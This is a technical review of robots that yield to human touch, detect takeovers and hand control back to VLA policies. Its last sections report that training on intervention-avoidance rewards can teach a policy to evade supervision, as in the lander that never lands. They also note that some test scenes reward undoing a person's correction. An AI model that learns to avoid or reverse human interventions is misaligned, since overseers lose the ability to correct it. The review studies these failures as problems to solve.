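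In simulation, the standing robot followed the commanded stiffness across this range. An ordinary tracker trained with the same pushes behaved like a spring of 500 to 550 N/m, so a person would need more than 100 N to move its hand 20 cm. In unexpected collisions, such as a hand catching the corner of a table, SoftMimic hit with roughly half the force of the ordinary tracker.

Training to yield made SoftMimic's controller less accurate in free movement. The average position error of points on the body rose from 3 to 6 cm in a difficult dance, though it barely changed in walking. SoftMimic also needs a separate policy for each recorded motion, which makes it impractical under a VLA that keeps producing new motions.

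GentleHumanoid avoids this restriction by calculating the response during training instead of storing examples. It treats the shoulders, elbows and hands as small imaginary masses. A spring and damper pull each mass towards the recorded motion while a simulated person or object pulls it elsewhere. The simulator calculates where the masses would go, and the reward depends on how closely the robot matches the result. Lu and colleagues took the end points of the pulls from recorded human postures, so that the forces on an elbow and a hand are consistent with somebody moving the whole arm.

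GentleHumanoid's adjustable force limit caps the pull of the imaginary spring. According to *CEER2* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the limit ranges from 5 to 15 N, and the spring's stiffness is that limit divided by 5 cm. With a limit of 10 N, the stiffness is 200 N/m, so the force reaches 10 N at 5 cm and rises no further. An ordinary spring with the same stiffness would pull with 40 N at 20 cm.

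The cap suits a takeover because resistance stops growing at the limit, however far the person moves the arm. On the real robot, the force needed to move the wrist stayed close to the chosen limit in different postures, with occasional overshoots of 1 to 3 N. Only the upper body yields this way. Training applied fairly small forces to the shoulders because the recorded postures varied little there.

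CHIP achieves a similar result by changing the policy's input instead of the reward. Suppose the simulator pushes a hand to the left with 10 N, and the hand should give 2 cm per newton. CHIP shows the policy a goal 20 cm to the right of the recorded position, but still rewards it for having the hand at the recorded position. The policy earns the most reward when the hand ends up 20 cm to the left of the goal, so it learns to yield to the push. The recorded motion needs no editing, so the method works for running and dancing as well as standing. In free movement, CHIP's hand and head positions were as accurate as those of trackers with no compliance.

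In one test of CHIP, two robots had to lift a large box or ball together. They succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts with CHIP, in eight with a controller trained without pushes, and in one with a push-trained controller, which squeezed the object so hard that it became unstable. But for heavier boxes, the operator had to make the hands stiffer, reducing their give from 5 cm per newton to 2 cm. At the softest setting, each kilogram in the hand would in theory pull it down by about half a metre. A robot that carries things therefore needs some way to yield to a person without dropping its load.

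### CompliantWBC on a 70-kilogram robot

Most of this research uses the G1, which weighs about 35 kg. In *CompliantWBC*, Do, Trinh and colleagues (2026) worked with a 70 kg humanoid and wanted its hips and legs to yield as well as its arms. During training, they applied forces to the wrists, elbows, torso, hips and knees. The forces on the pelvis were mostly downward, like those from a heavy load.

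CompliantWBC trains in two stages. The first stage trains a base policy together with a force encoder, a network that estimates outside forces from recent body measurements. The base policy's reward depends on how close each pushed body part is to the position a spring law would give for the true force. The second stage freezes both networks and trains a small residual policy that only corrects the base policy's target.

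The residual can shift each target by at most 5 cm. Since the stiffness is fixed, this also limits the force it can add, for example to 10 N at 200 N/m. A residual that changed motor commands directly would have no such limit in newtons.

The correction is useful because the force encoder estimates a force's direction better than its size. The encoder's median direction error fell from 33 degrees for forces of 1 to 5 N to 19 degrees above 100 N. It overestimated light forces by a factor of more than two and underestimated the heaviest by about 20 per cent. The robot therefore tends to yield in roughly the right direction but by the wrong distance.

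In 100 simulated trials, the pushed body part was on average 3.81 cm from its ideal position without the residual and 2.58 cm with it. Giving the base policy the true force instead reduced the error to 2.44 cm, so the residual removed nearly all of the error caused by inaccurate force estimates.

The full system completed 98 per cent of trials, compared with 91 per cent for a version of GentleHumanoid rebuilt for this robot and 59 per cent for TWIST2's stiff motion controller. CompliantWBC's tracking error without contact was about twice TWIST2's. In a test on the real robot, an operator handed it a 100 N bar, and it yielded at the wrists, spread the load through its torso and hips, and kept walking. Do and colleagues describe this task and four others but do not report how often the robot succeeded, so the evidence for a heavy robot still comes mostly from simulation.

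### ILA: changing the motion and keeping the controller

Retraining a motion controller can erase skills that took a lot of data to learn. *ILA* (Cai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the controller unchanged and alters the reference motion it follows. A separate network, the adapter, receives the planned motion, recent body measurements and the controller's previous commands. It outputs corrections for the 14 arm joints over the next 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. The controller tracks the corrected motion as accurately as it can, which helps the person because the target now moves with their hand.

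The adapter learns from pairs of motions. Each pair contains an original motion and a version in which the arms move smoothly to a different posture, hold it and return. The simulator pulls the hands from the original towards the altered version, and the adapter learns to predict the difference. It also classifies the current situation as no contact, yielding, holding or recovery. When there is no contact, the correct prediction is zero, so the arm returns to the original motion after release.

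In simulation, a force guided one hand towards each of 81 targets at three maximum strengths, for a total of 243 trials per controller. The table gives the average remaining distance between the hand and its target. For comparison, the researchers also retrained each controller to yield.

| Controller | Original | Retrained | With ILA | Falls, original | Falls, with ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
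| MotionTracking | 17.8 cm | 12.8 cm | 5.7 cm | 2.9% | 0% |
| MimicLite | 10.2 cm | 9.9 cm | 3.7 cm | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| SONIC | 14.9 cm | 12.8 cm | 3.7 cm | 6.2% | 2.1% |

The researchers trained the adapter, ILA, only with MotionTracking. To use it with MimicLite and SONIC, they converted only joint order, coordinates and timing. Their retrained controllers did worse, though CompliantBot's results suggest that a different training method could do better. When nothing pulled on the robot, ILA increased joint error by 0.5 per cent with MotionTracking, 2 per cent with MimicLite and 9 per cent with SONIC.

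The simulated hand pulled with 8 N for each centimetre of remaining distance, up to a limit of 20, 40 or 60 N. At 5.7 cm, it could still be pulling with 20 to 46 N, depending on the limit, so a remaining distance of 4 to 6 cm does not mean that the arm moved freely.

In hardware tests on a G1, each controller had ten attempts at each of three tasks. In one task, the researchers tried to pull the robot's wrist out to the side and up to shoulder height. With the original controllers, the wrist never reached shoulder height, even at average peak forces of 70 to 77 N. With ILA, it reached it every time on all three controllers, at average forces of 11 to 19 N.

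The robots also had to support an object with one hand while someone disturbed the other arm, and to complete a three-cycle handshake led by a person. The original controllers failed every attempt at both tasks. The versions with ILA passed every attempt, although ten passes do not rule out an occasional failure. GentleHumanoid and MotionTracking's own compliant version also passed every attempt, so the tests separate soft controllers from stiff ones but do not show which soft one is best.

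ILA corrects only the arms. Parsuram and colleagues built an adapter for SONIC that changes the whole body's motion and lets the user set a stiffness from 40 to 600 N/m. They first made SONIC stiffer with the push training described above, because the adapter depends on the controller reaching the altered pose under load. Training a controller to resist pushes can therefore be a useful first step if another network moves the target. In CEER2, Luo and colleagues also train a stiff controller with pushes, then freeze it and train separate networks above it to yield.

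### The case for explicit control

In *Minimalist Compliance Control* (MCC), Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot can yield without a learned motion controller. MCC estimates each joint's torque from motor current or voltage, subtracts the part due to gravity, and calculates the wrench (the combined force and torque) on the robot's hand. An admittance controller then shifts the hand's target in response, and an inverse-kinematics solver turns the new target into joint angles. Any policy that outputs hand positions can run on top of MCC.

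They object to learned compliance because a network doesn't guarantee that the robot will respond in the right direction or in time, and can produce sudden spikes of force in the real world. They argue that direction and timing matter more for safety than knowing the exact force. CompliantWBC's results partly support them, since rough force estimates were enough for good yielding. But its learned encoder also got the direction roughly right, particularly under heavy loads, although nothing guaranteed this.

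MCC's average force error was 0.69 N on ToddlerBot, a small humanoid, and 1.05 N on an ARX arm. In a whiteboard drawing task on ToddlerBot, it kept the hand within 16 mm of the desired path on average, compared with 22 and 58 mm for two learned controllers. ToddlerBot placed an egg on a slice of bread with a spatula in 16 of 20 attempts using MCC, compared with 8 using plain position control.

Cai and colleagues got a less favourable result when they adapted MCC to the G1 and ran it through their simulation. With MCC, the hand was 11.2 cm from its target on average, compared with 17.8 cm with the original MotionTracking controller and 5.7 cm with ILA. The robot fell in 4.5 per cent of MCC's trials and in none of ILA's. GentleHumanoid brought the hand closest to its target, at 2.6 cm, but moved the arm nobody was pulling by about 11 degrees, compared with 3 for both MCC and ILA.

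Each team's method did best in that team's own test, probably in part because the tasks differed. MCC ignores forces from the robot's own acceleration. This is reasonable for drawing on a whiteboard, but the simulated G1 was walking and dancing, so MCC could register some of the robot's own movement as a push.

Balance is another difficulty for explicit control of legged robots. Li and colleagues added an admittance layer to a conventional walking controller and gave it the true force. With the layer's spring set to 50 N/m, a 10 N pull should move the wrist 20 cm, and it moved 19 cm. But the robot completed only half of the trials, compared with three-quarters without the layer and all of them with CompliantBot. The walking controller could not keep up with the motion that the layer commanded.

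### Retrain, retrofit or use explicit control

Explicit control is the natural first choice for a bolted-down arm, or for a humanoid that does slow work with its hands, because an engineer can check the controller's force estimate, set its stiffness to zero for a takeover and add the energy limits from the previous section. It needs motors that an outside force can turn. Shi and colleagues exclude self-locking gears, and heavy static friction or play in the gears would require extra modelling.

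A retrofit makes sense when a humanoid already has a good motion controller. It preserves most of that controller's accuracy, and ILA's network takes only about half a millisecond to run. But if the adapter crashes or does not detect a hand, the robot goes back to tracking the original motion with a stiff controller, and the person would have no warning. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the stiff controller resisted more than 70 N.

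Retraining builds yielding into the controller that keeps the robot upright, so there is no separate adapter to fail. It is the better option if people may push any part of the body, or if the legs have to take part in the response. It can also take little compute. Each CompliantBot motion-tracking policy trained in about six hours on one consumer graphics card, whereas CHIP's more general controllers took four days on 64 data-centre processors.

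A controller with an adjustable stiffness or force limit is better for a takeover than one with a fixed response, because software that recognises a deliberate hold can soften the robot without switching controllers. Engineers still have to measure whether the setting works. Luo and colleagues found that a single policy trained at several stiffnesses tended to respond in much the same way to all of them, so they trained ten separate networks and blended their outputs.

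Even at SoftMimic's minimum stiffness, the hand returns to its target when the person lets go. CHIP has an option that moves the target instead:

new target = α × hand position + (1 − α) × old target

With α = 0.05 and 50 updates a second, half the gap closes in about 0.27 seconds. The person can then let go, and the hand stays where they put it until the task-level policy sends a new target.

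## Making the task-level policy let go

A yielding motion controller alone cannot make a takeover last. Suppose a humanoid is putting a cup on a shelf, and a person pulls its hand down to the table because the shelf is loose. The arm follows, but the VLA still has the instruction to put the cup on the shelf, so its next actions lift the cup back up.

Developers want a VLA to recover from a slip or a knock, but a human takeover gives it much the same input. *TaF-VLA* (2026) calls standard models effectively "force-blind", because cameras do not measure contact forces and training data rarely describes them. Other software therefore has to detect the takeover and keep the VLA's actions from reaching the arm.

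### Old actions in the queue

A robot executes the actions in a VLA's chunk one after another. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026), each chunk for a small arm contains ten joint targets. At the intended 30 actions a second, a chunk lasts a third of a second. In bench tests, the arm managed only 18.5 to 19.9 actions a second, so a chunk took just over half a second.

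During that time, the robot receives new camera images, but in the usual set-up the model doesn't use them until the chunk ends. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) calls this an open-loop blind spot. If somebody grabs the arm just after a chunk starts, the robot first carries out a third of a second of actions computed before the grab. At 0.3 metres per second, its target moves 10 cm in that time. If the model then takes 0.1 seconds to compute the next chunk, the first action based on an image of the person comes 0.43 seconds after the grab. The robot in Kim and colleagues can respond sooner, because a new chunk replaces whatever remains of the old one as soon as it arrives.

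The type of action determines what the person feels in the meantime. The ten joint targets are absolute, so each one is a posture on the old path. If the person has moved the hand off that path, the arm pulls it back, and a stiffer arm pulls harder. Other VLAs output relative actions, such as one centimetre up, which would keep moving the hand in the old direction from wherever the person had put it.

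Shorter chunks reduce the delay but don't make the robot yield. *VLA-Corrector* monitors the camera images and cuts a chunk short when the robot keeps drifting from its expected course. It would probably react to a grab sooner than an ordinary VLA. But the model then replans for the same instruction, so the arm also heads back to the shelf sooner.

Software could change the instruction instead. Kim and colleagues send the instruction with every request to the model, so replacing "put the cup on the shelf" with "hold still" can affect the next chunk without retraining. They have not tested interrupting a task this way or measured how long the switch takes. A VLA may also fail to follow the new wording. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a general vision-language model directs a VLA, and the VLA delivered a knife even after the supervising model reworded its request for a peeler. Emptying the queue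 and blocking new actions is safer than instructing the VLA to stop.

### From the first grip to the hand-back

A takeover begins when the robot detects a hand and makes its arm less stiff. If the person keeps hold, the robot has to discard its queued actions, secure whatever it is carrying and follow the person. When the person finishes, the robot has to look at the scene again and either resume or ask what to do.

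Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, built a working version of the switch from VLA to person. Two people supervise twelve robots, and each robot's software is always in one of four states:

- Model: the robot executes the VLA's action chunks.
- Takeover: the robot deletes its remaining actions and stands by.
- Human-in-the-loop: a person steers the robot through a virtual-reality interface.
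- Reset: the robot locks in place while a worker rearranges the scene.

The takeover signal has the highest priority and the VLA's actions have the lowest. The robot switches from standby to human control when the virtual-reality connection is ready. A separate process handles network traffic so that a slow connection doesn't delay the motor control loop.

In the system Zhai and colleagues describe, a remote signal triggers the takeover. One worker watches the robots and presses a key on a portable Bluetooth keyboard when a robot is about to fail. A small vision-language model, trained on the moments when the worker pressed the key, can also trigger a takeover. A second person then steers the robot from a distance. As described, the system would not change state if someone grabbed an arm.

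A contact detector could replace the keyboard, but the rule for returning control would have to be stricter. Under the published rules, a robot returns to the model state when the server sends it new actions. Without a virtual-reality connection to keep the robot under human control, one late chunk of actions could end the takeover while the person was still holding the arm. The robot should reject all actions from the VLA until the person hands back control.

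The gripper needs its own rule. When the queue is deleted, the gripper should normally stay closed if the robot is carrying a cup, but it should open if it has closed on somebody's finger. *Assistron* (2026), a system for joystick users, suspends the VLA's gripper command when the VLA is about to grasp or release something, and lets the user control the gripper instead. A person holding a robot's wrist can't control its fingers this way, so the designers would have to add a button or teach the robot to release an object when somebody tugs on it.

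Remote takeovers often start with a jerk, because the operator's hand is in a different posture from the robot's. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) reduces this by aligning the two postures beforehand and blending the robot's hand command over two seconds. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) applies the operator's movements relative to the robot's current posture. It also has a shared mode, in which the VLA keeps controlling the robot and the person adds small corrections. Someone who holds the arm avoids the mismatch at the start, because the arm is already where their hand is. There can still be a mismatch when they let go, because the VLA's first new target may be far from where they left the arm.

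The end of a takeover is hard to detect from force alone. *Assistron* can count any nonzero joystick reading as an intervention because a joystick at rest reads zero, but a force estimate is almost never zero. Even a perfect force sensor would not show whether a person had finished or had only let go to change their grip. The robot should therefore stay where it is when the person lets go, and resume only after a separate signal, such as a word or a button press.

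*Body and Soul* describes a procedure for returning control to the VLA after a supervising model, rather than a person, has taken over. The supervising model moves the robot until the target is visible and within reach, keeps hold of any object it is carrying, and repeats the instruction for the current stage. It then lets the VLA act briefly and checks whether the task is progressing. In the peeler episode, the supervising model guided the gripper to the peeler and handed back control, and the VLA, which had earlier delivered the knife, completed the task. The gripper's position can evidently influence a VLA when verbal instructions do not. But this is a single episode, and a person who leaves the cup on the table can't count on the VLA to leave it there.

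*Pixel-UMI* (2026) smooths the return to policy control with real-time chunking, which fixes the first part of a new chunk of actions and generates the rest to fit. After a physical takeover, the fixed part should start from the arm's current position, because actions left over from before the takeover would bring back the old plan.

Whether the robot should resume its task depends on what the person changed. If they only guided the arm around a vase, the instruction still stands. If they took the cup off the shelf and put it on the table, resuming would undo what they did. Having the robot ask "Should I still put this on the shelf?" takes a few seconds and is the better choice whenever the person has moved the object the task is about.

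### Stopping halfway through a task

Developers can also train a VLA itself to stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, found that training a model not to start a task does not ensure that it will stop one already under way. In simulation, they let an ordinary VLA begin a task and then gave control to a version trained not to do that task. No person touched the robot in these tests, but the second policy started in much the same situation as a VLA after an interruption, with the arm partway through the job and often holding something.

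One of the models had learned to refuse a task by returning the arm to its home position. From a normal start, it never turned on a stove that it was supposed to leave off. But it turned the stove on in 97.5 per cent of trials when it received control early in the task, and in every trial when it received control halfway. In a task with a wine bottle, it never completed the forbidden placement, but it dropped the bottle in 65 per cent of the halfway trials.

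Their own method, SAFI, starts from recordings of the forbidden task. At every point in a recording, it replaces the arm's actions with a command not to move and repeats the gripper's command at that point, so a closed hand stays closed. The VLA then trains on these altered recordings together with unaltered recordings of other tasks:

loss = error against holding still (forbidden task) + error against the original actions (other tasks)

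Both errors are average absolute differences between predicted and desired actions. Without the second term, the model also stopped doing all other tasks.

The table compares SAFI with several alternatives on 11 simulated tasks. Incidents are mostly dropped objects. The last column averages the published success rates on permitted tasks from a normal start.

| Training | Completed forbidden task | Physical incidents | Success on other tasks |
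|---|---|---|---|
| None (original VLA) | 99.7% | 12.1% | 96% |
| Raise error on the forbidden task | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Scramble internal signals for it | 50.6% | 14.4% | 98% |
| Penalise its actions, keep the others | 31.9% | 19.9% | 96% |
| Return to home position | 11.6% | 4.1% | 88% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% | 95% |

Most of the original VLA's incidents happened as it completed the task, when the object fell into the basket. The model trained to raise its error rarely completed the task, but in every trial it sent arm commands at the controller's limits, which a person standing beside the robot would be unlikely to consider stopping.

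SAFI works because its training examples include the middle of the task. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that learned to hold still only at points before the gripper closed. It never did the forbidden task from a normal start, but after a mid-task handover it completed the task in 100 per cent of trials in one group of tasks and 98.7 per cent in another. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole recording, completion fell to 0.6 per cent in both groups. Developers who want a robot to stop on request therefore have to train and test it starting partway through a task.

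The method applies only where holding still is safe. Before training, Liu and colleagues check that a simple scripted hold prevents the task from finishing and causes no incident, and they exclude tasks that fail this check. A robot pouring boiling water or holding a pan over a flame would need another response, such as tipping the kettle back or setting the pan down. The learned hold also drifts. In one group of tasks, doubling the observation time raised the average movement of the held object from 4.8 to 6.6 cm and the completion rate for the forbidden task from 6.9 to 9.4 per cent. All of those completions came from one task, in which the gripper gradually lost contact with a bowl.

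The scripted hold kept objects closer to their starting positions than SAFI did. Once other software has detected a takeover, it can use the scripted hold without the VLA. SAFI's training makes more sense as a backup, in case the VLA gets control back too soon. Neither method makes the arm yield, since a stiff robot that holds still also resists the person trying to move it.

### Interrupts that don't wait for the large model

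In some robots, a large general-purpose model acts as an agent that chooses the next step and runs a VLA to carry it out. The agent waits while the VLA runs. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent write a short Python program, called a tripwire, each time it starts the VLA. The program runs alongside the VLA and can query a smaller vision-language model about where a person is. It combines the answers with depth measurements and its record of earlier checks.

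If the tripwire detects the condition it checks for, the robot stops at once, even in the middle of an action chunk, and holds still. The agent starts to reason about what to do only after the robot has stopped. On a real arm, a check took 0.24 seconds on average and a decision by the agent took 4.3 seconds, so a robot that waited for the agent before stopping could keep moving for several seconds.

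The main test used 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person gets in the way, moves objects or works near the robot. The strongest VLA succeeded in 61.9 per cent of scenes without the person and 20.8 per cent with the person. An agent that looked at the scene only between VLA runs avoided touching the person in 61.3 per cent of trials. With tripwires, it avoided touching the person in 81.3 per cent, and its task success with the person present rose from 31.0 to 38.7 per cent. The simulation pauses while the models compute, which hides some of the delay.

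The agent had to keep rewriting its tripwires, because safety fell back to 61.3 per cent when it wrote one at the start and kept it. A simple rule that stopped the robot whenever the person was within 60 cm was safer, at 86.0 per cent, but the robot completed only 16.1 per cent of its tasks. Using a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, as the agent did not help. Safety was 73.8 per cent, and task success stayed about the same.

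Nothing pauses on the real arm. The agent with tripwires hung up a mug or a towel in 25 of 40 trials in which a researcher blocked the arm's path or moved the object. The agent without tripwires succeeded in 5, and the VLA alone in 1.

These tests measure how well a robot avoids people. Any contact counts as a failure, so a robot that yielded to a hand on its arm would still fail the trial. The tripwires use images, depth and the robot's position, but not force. The same mechanism could respond to touch if Chen and colleagues added a contact signal, but the arm would have to yield when pushed during the four seconds it waits for the agent, because a stiff arm could keep someone's fingers trapped for that long.

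Some of the scenes also reward the robot for overriding the person. In one type of scene, the person closes a refrigerator or turns on a tap, and the robot is supposed to restore the earlier state or adjust its plan. Restoring it makes sense if the person closed the door by accident, but if they wanted it closed, the robot would be undoing their correction.

### A push as load, disturbance or guidance

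Giving a VLA force measurements does not determine how it will respond to a person. Most force-aware models use force to do contact tasks better, such as wiping or plugging in a cable. *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. ForceVLA takes wrist force as an extra input, TA-VLA takes joint torque and also learns to predict it, and ForceVLA2 outputs a target force along with a target position. *PSR* (2026) trains a model to forecast how a contact will develop. That forecast could help recognise a takeover, since a force the task does not explain may come from a person, but *PSR* uses it only to choose better actions.

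CompVLA outputs a stiffness for each direction and a shift of the target that produces the pressing force. It works these out from images and language, without using a force sensor while the robot runs. When it erases a whiteboard, the arm is soft towards and away from the board and stiff along it. A person could pull the eraser off the board fairly easily but would struggle to slide it sideways.

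Some designs could respond to a person by pushing harder. Murugan, Zhao and Duan (2026), in *Force2Act*, wanted a robot to handle heavier objects than those in its training data, so their policy scales its planned force with the force it has recently measured. Between plans, which last 0.53 seconds, a second controller adjusts the pressure at every step. When the robot moves an object by pressing on it, friction sets the pressure that it needs:

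pressing force ≥ sideways load / friction coefficient

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the controller has to press at least 20 N harder for each extra 10 N of load. This response helps when a block is heavier than expected. But if a person pulls back on the hand to stop it, the controller could treat the pull as load and press harder, up to a fixed maximum. Murugan and colleagues tested the method on objects and surfaces, where it works well, but not with a person pulling on the arm.

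A takeover also has to cancel any force the VLA has requested. In *Opt2VLA* (2026), a humanoid's VLA sends its motion controller a position for the hand and a desired contact force. If the software cancelled only the position, a request to press with 20 N could remain active while somebody tried to lift the hand away.

Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, treat a push as a message. They present physical corrections as a complement to VLAs, which rarely model force, but their own robot runs a conventional task planner. A network estimates what a person means by a push of about half a second to two seconds and chooses one of five responses:

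- Guide: bend the next part of the path.
- Yield: keep a larger safety distance around the work area.
- Slow: follow the same path at a lower speed.
- Stop: hold the current position until the person taps the arm repeatedly.
- Switch: go to the other of two possible targets.

The network's average score over the five responses was 0.904, where 1 is perfect. It missed about 11 per cent of the stops, and it most often confused "guide" with "yield", since people push sideways for both. It needed information about the task, scoring only 0.583 when given just the force and the robot's speed. Comparing the push with the directions of the two targets especially helped it recognise which one the person wanted.

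"Guide" changes the path but not the goal. The bend grows smoothly from zero and returns to zero, so the path still ends at the original target. If someone guided the arm away from the shelf, it would go around and put the cup there anyway. To change the outcome, they need "stop" or "switch", and "switch" works only if the planner already has the other target. A VLA has no explicit list of targets from which a push could select.

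MIT's *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes a method from MIT and NVIDIA that lets a person correct a learned policy's actions without retraining it. The person nudges the arm, and the robot chooses the feasible sequence of actions closest to what they seem to want. The method's success rate was 21 per cent higher than that of an alternative method. It suits a robot that has reached for the wrong bowl, because the policy can already produce a movement towards the right one. If every sequence the policy produces ends with the cup on the shelf, the nudge can change only the route, and the person still needs a way to stop the policy.

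## Learning from a takeover without learning to avoid the next one

A person who pulls a robot's hand away from a loose shelf may have to do it again with the next cup. The arm yielded and the software dropped the old plan, but the policy did not change. To spare people the repetition, developers can train the policy on the takeover. Using the person's movement as an example can teach the robot a better way to do the task, but scoring the interruption as a failure may teach it to prevent interruptions.

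### A push as evidence about the task

Impedance control treats a push as a disturbance, so the arm moves aside and then springs back. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what they want. Their robot plans its path by maximising a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as a cup's height or its distance from a laptop. The designers choose the features, and the robot adjusts the weights when somebody pushes it.

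The software first bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person wanted. It then assumes that people correct a robot in a roughly rational way:

P(corrected path) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(corrected path) − λ × ‖corrected path − planned path‖²)

Here θ is the list of weights the person has in mind, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. A correction is likely if it improves the task a lot, by the person's standards, for little pushing. Searching for the most probable weights, with a preference for ones near the initial guess, leads after some approximations to a simple update:

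new θ = old θ + α × [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

Suppose that a robot is carrying a mug 0.5 m above a table and its plan has ten points left, so the heights add up to 5 m. The weight on height is zero, and a fixed penalty for leaving the usual height keeps the mug where it is. A person pushes the mug down, and the heights on the bent path add up to 4.4 m. With α = 0.5, the weight on height becomes 0.5 × (4.4 − 5.0) = −0.3. If the fixed penalty is the square of the distance from 0.5 m, the robot now maximises

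reward = −0.3 × height − (height − 0.5)²

at each point. The maximum is at 0.35 m, so the robot carries the mug 15 cm lower for the rest of the task, with nobody holding it down. Another update of the same size would lower it to 0.2 m.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint Kinova arm that carried a cup badly, tilting it, holding it too high, or moving it over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, people pushed with less effort and for less time than under plain impedance control, and the cup followed the desired path more closely. Participants' rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. But the robot did not become more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode".

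All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them which path to aim for. The researchers also gave the robot the one feature each correction was about. A robot whose only features are height and speed can't learn that a shelf is loose. Someone who pulled its hand down to the table would instead teach it to carry cups low.

Real pushes are also imprecise. A person who pushes a mug down may tilt it a little, so the update also changes the weight on tilt. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning and reduce it by updating only the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. That doesn't help when a passing elbow bumps the robot, because the contact wasn't meant to correct anything. A robot that learns from an accidental contact keeps the error, so it should require stronger evidence that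 a contact was deliberate before learning from it than before yielding to it.

### Nudging a policy while it runs

Current policies are neural networks with no separate weight for height that a correction could adjust, so developers turn corrections into training examples, often using DAgger (dataset aggregation). They run the policy, collect human corrections in the situations it gets into, and train on the enlarged dataset. In the common robot version, the person takes over completely and demonstrates the right movement.

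*Compliant Residual DAgger* (CR-DAgger; Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy keep running while a person corrects it. The person holds a handle near the robot's gripper and presses a key on it to mark when a correction starts and ends. A fairly stiff admittance controller, set to about 1,000 N/m, lets the robot's hand give slightly. The person can feel through the handle where the policy is moving the robot and add only the change they want.

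A small residual policy learns to reproduce the person's corrections. The original policy plans from camera images once a second, and the residual policy adjusts its output 50 times a second, using force readings that the original doesn't receive. The residual policy outputs a shift in position and the expected contact force. Positions alone would not be enough, because the person's hand helped produce them and won't be there when the robot works alone.

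Training data also has to show when no correction is needed, so Xu and colleagues included the uncorrected stretches with a target change of zero. They sampled more from the moments just after a correction began. Sampling more from the moments just before a correction made the policy worse, since those moments mostly show the robot going wrong.

The method was tested on standing books up on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys, with 50 correction episodes and 20 test trials per task.

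| Policy | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 20% |
| Residual trained on full takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| Residual trained on nudges | 100% | 70% |

Policies trained on takeovers probably did worse because of how takeovers begin. The robot may be pressing on a book when the person takes control, and the person can't match that force at once, so the recording starts with a jolt. The trained policies sometimes made large, noisy movements too. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the gap of nine successes on the book task is unlikely to be due to chance.

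That stiffness suits nudges but not overrides, so a robot that people both teach and override also needs a soft mode. Xu and colleagues' takeover condition had such a mode, which set the stiffness to zero and deleted the queued commands.

This kind of training teaches the policy to copy what the person did. The loss has no term for how often people step in, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for preventing takeovers.

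### Scoring an intervention as a failure

A robot that copies the person also learns the person's mistakes. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash sets a poor example, but the timing shows that the car did something wrong shortly before. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains on that timing. Its reward is −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, with no separate reward for the task.

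On a real arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in every test after 20 minutes of training, and to unfold a cloth in 95 per cent of tests. In simulation, it could outperform its own supervisor. When the task was to turn a pen with a robot hand, the supervisor succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time, while RLIF reached 64 per cent and a takeover version of DAgger reached 29 per cent.

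These results depend on when the supervisor intervenes. Under RLIF, a policy that stands still scores 0 if nobody intervenes, the same as a policy that finishes the task unaided. The simulated supervisors prevented this because they nearly always stepped in when the robot's action was clearly worse than their own, and standing still is usually worse. When they intervened at random, average success on the pen task fell from 78 to 35 per cent.

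Real supervisors seem to fall in between. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised simulated robots. They tended to intervene when progress stalled, so an idle robot would have attracted their attention. But the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, so an intervention is weak evidence that the robot's last step was wrong. People who are not there to train the robot are likely to behave differently. Restaurant staff, for example, would probably grab a robot that was hitting a table and ignore one that stood idle in a corner.

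### The lander that never lands

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulate a moon landing with such a supervisor, one that stops the craft only if it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, which avoids every intervention but never completes the task.

The analysis describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible sets of frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the average number of interventions changes linearly across it, so the policies with the fewest interventions make up one face. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from the best action, that face shrinks to a single point, and avoiding interventions means doing the task perfectly. The face is large when the supervisor intervenes on only one dangerous action, and most policies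 on it may be useless.

Their own method, RIFT, chooses among those policies by staying close to the one the robot started with. It maximises

−(interventions) − ω × (difference from the starting policy)

where ω is small and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Take a single decision in which the starting policy lands safely with probability 0.6, crashes with 0.3 and hovers with 0.1. Interventions rule out crashing. RLIF has no reason to prefer either remaining option, and because its algorithm also favours variety, it would choose each half the time. RIFT keeps the original ratio of six to one, so it lands with probability 0.6 / 0.7, or 86 per cent.

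RIFT thus works when the interventions are informative or when the starting policy already contains useful knowledge of the task. In simulation, it handled delayed and randomly wrong interventions. It fails when the starting policy contains no useful knowledge beyond what the interventions provide. Pronovost and colleagues built such a case by training the starting policy on interventions alone. That policy landed nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed it. All the supervisors in their experiments were simulated and could only stop the robot.

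A reward for the task also discourages hovering. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, keeps this reward but subtracts a penalty from it in the last few steps before each intervention, with the largest penalty on the last step. It caps the penalties so that they don't outweigh the task reward when interventions are frequent.

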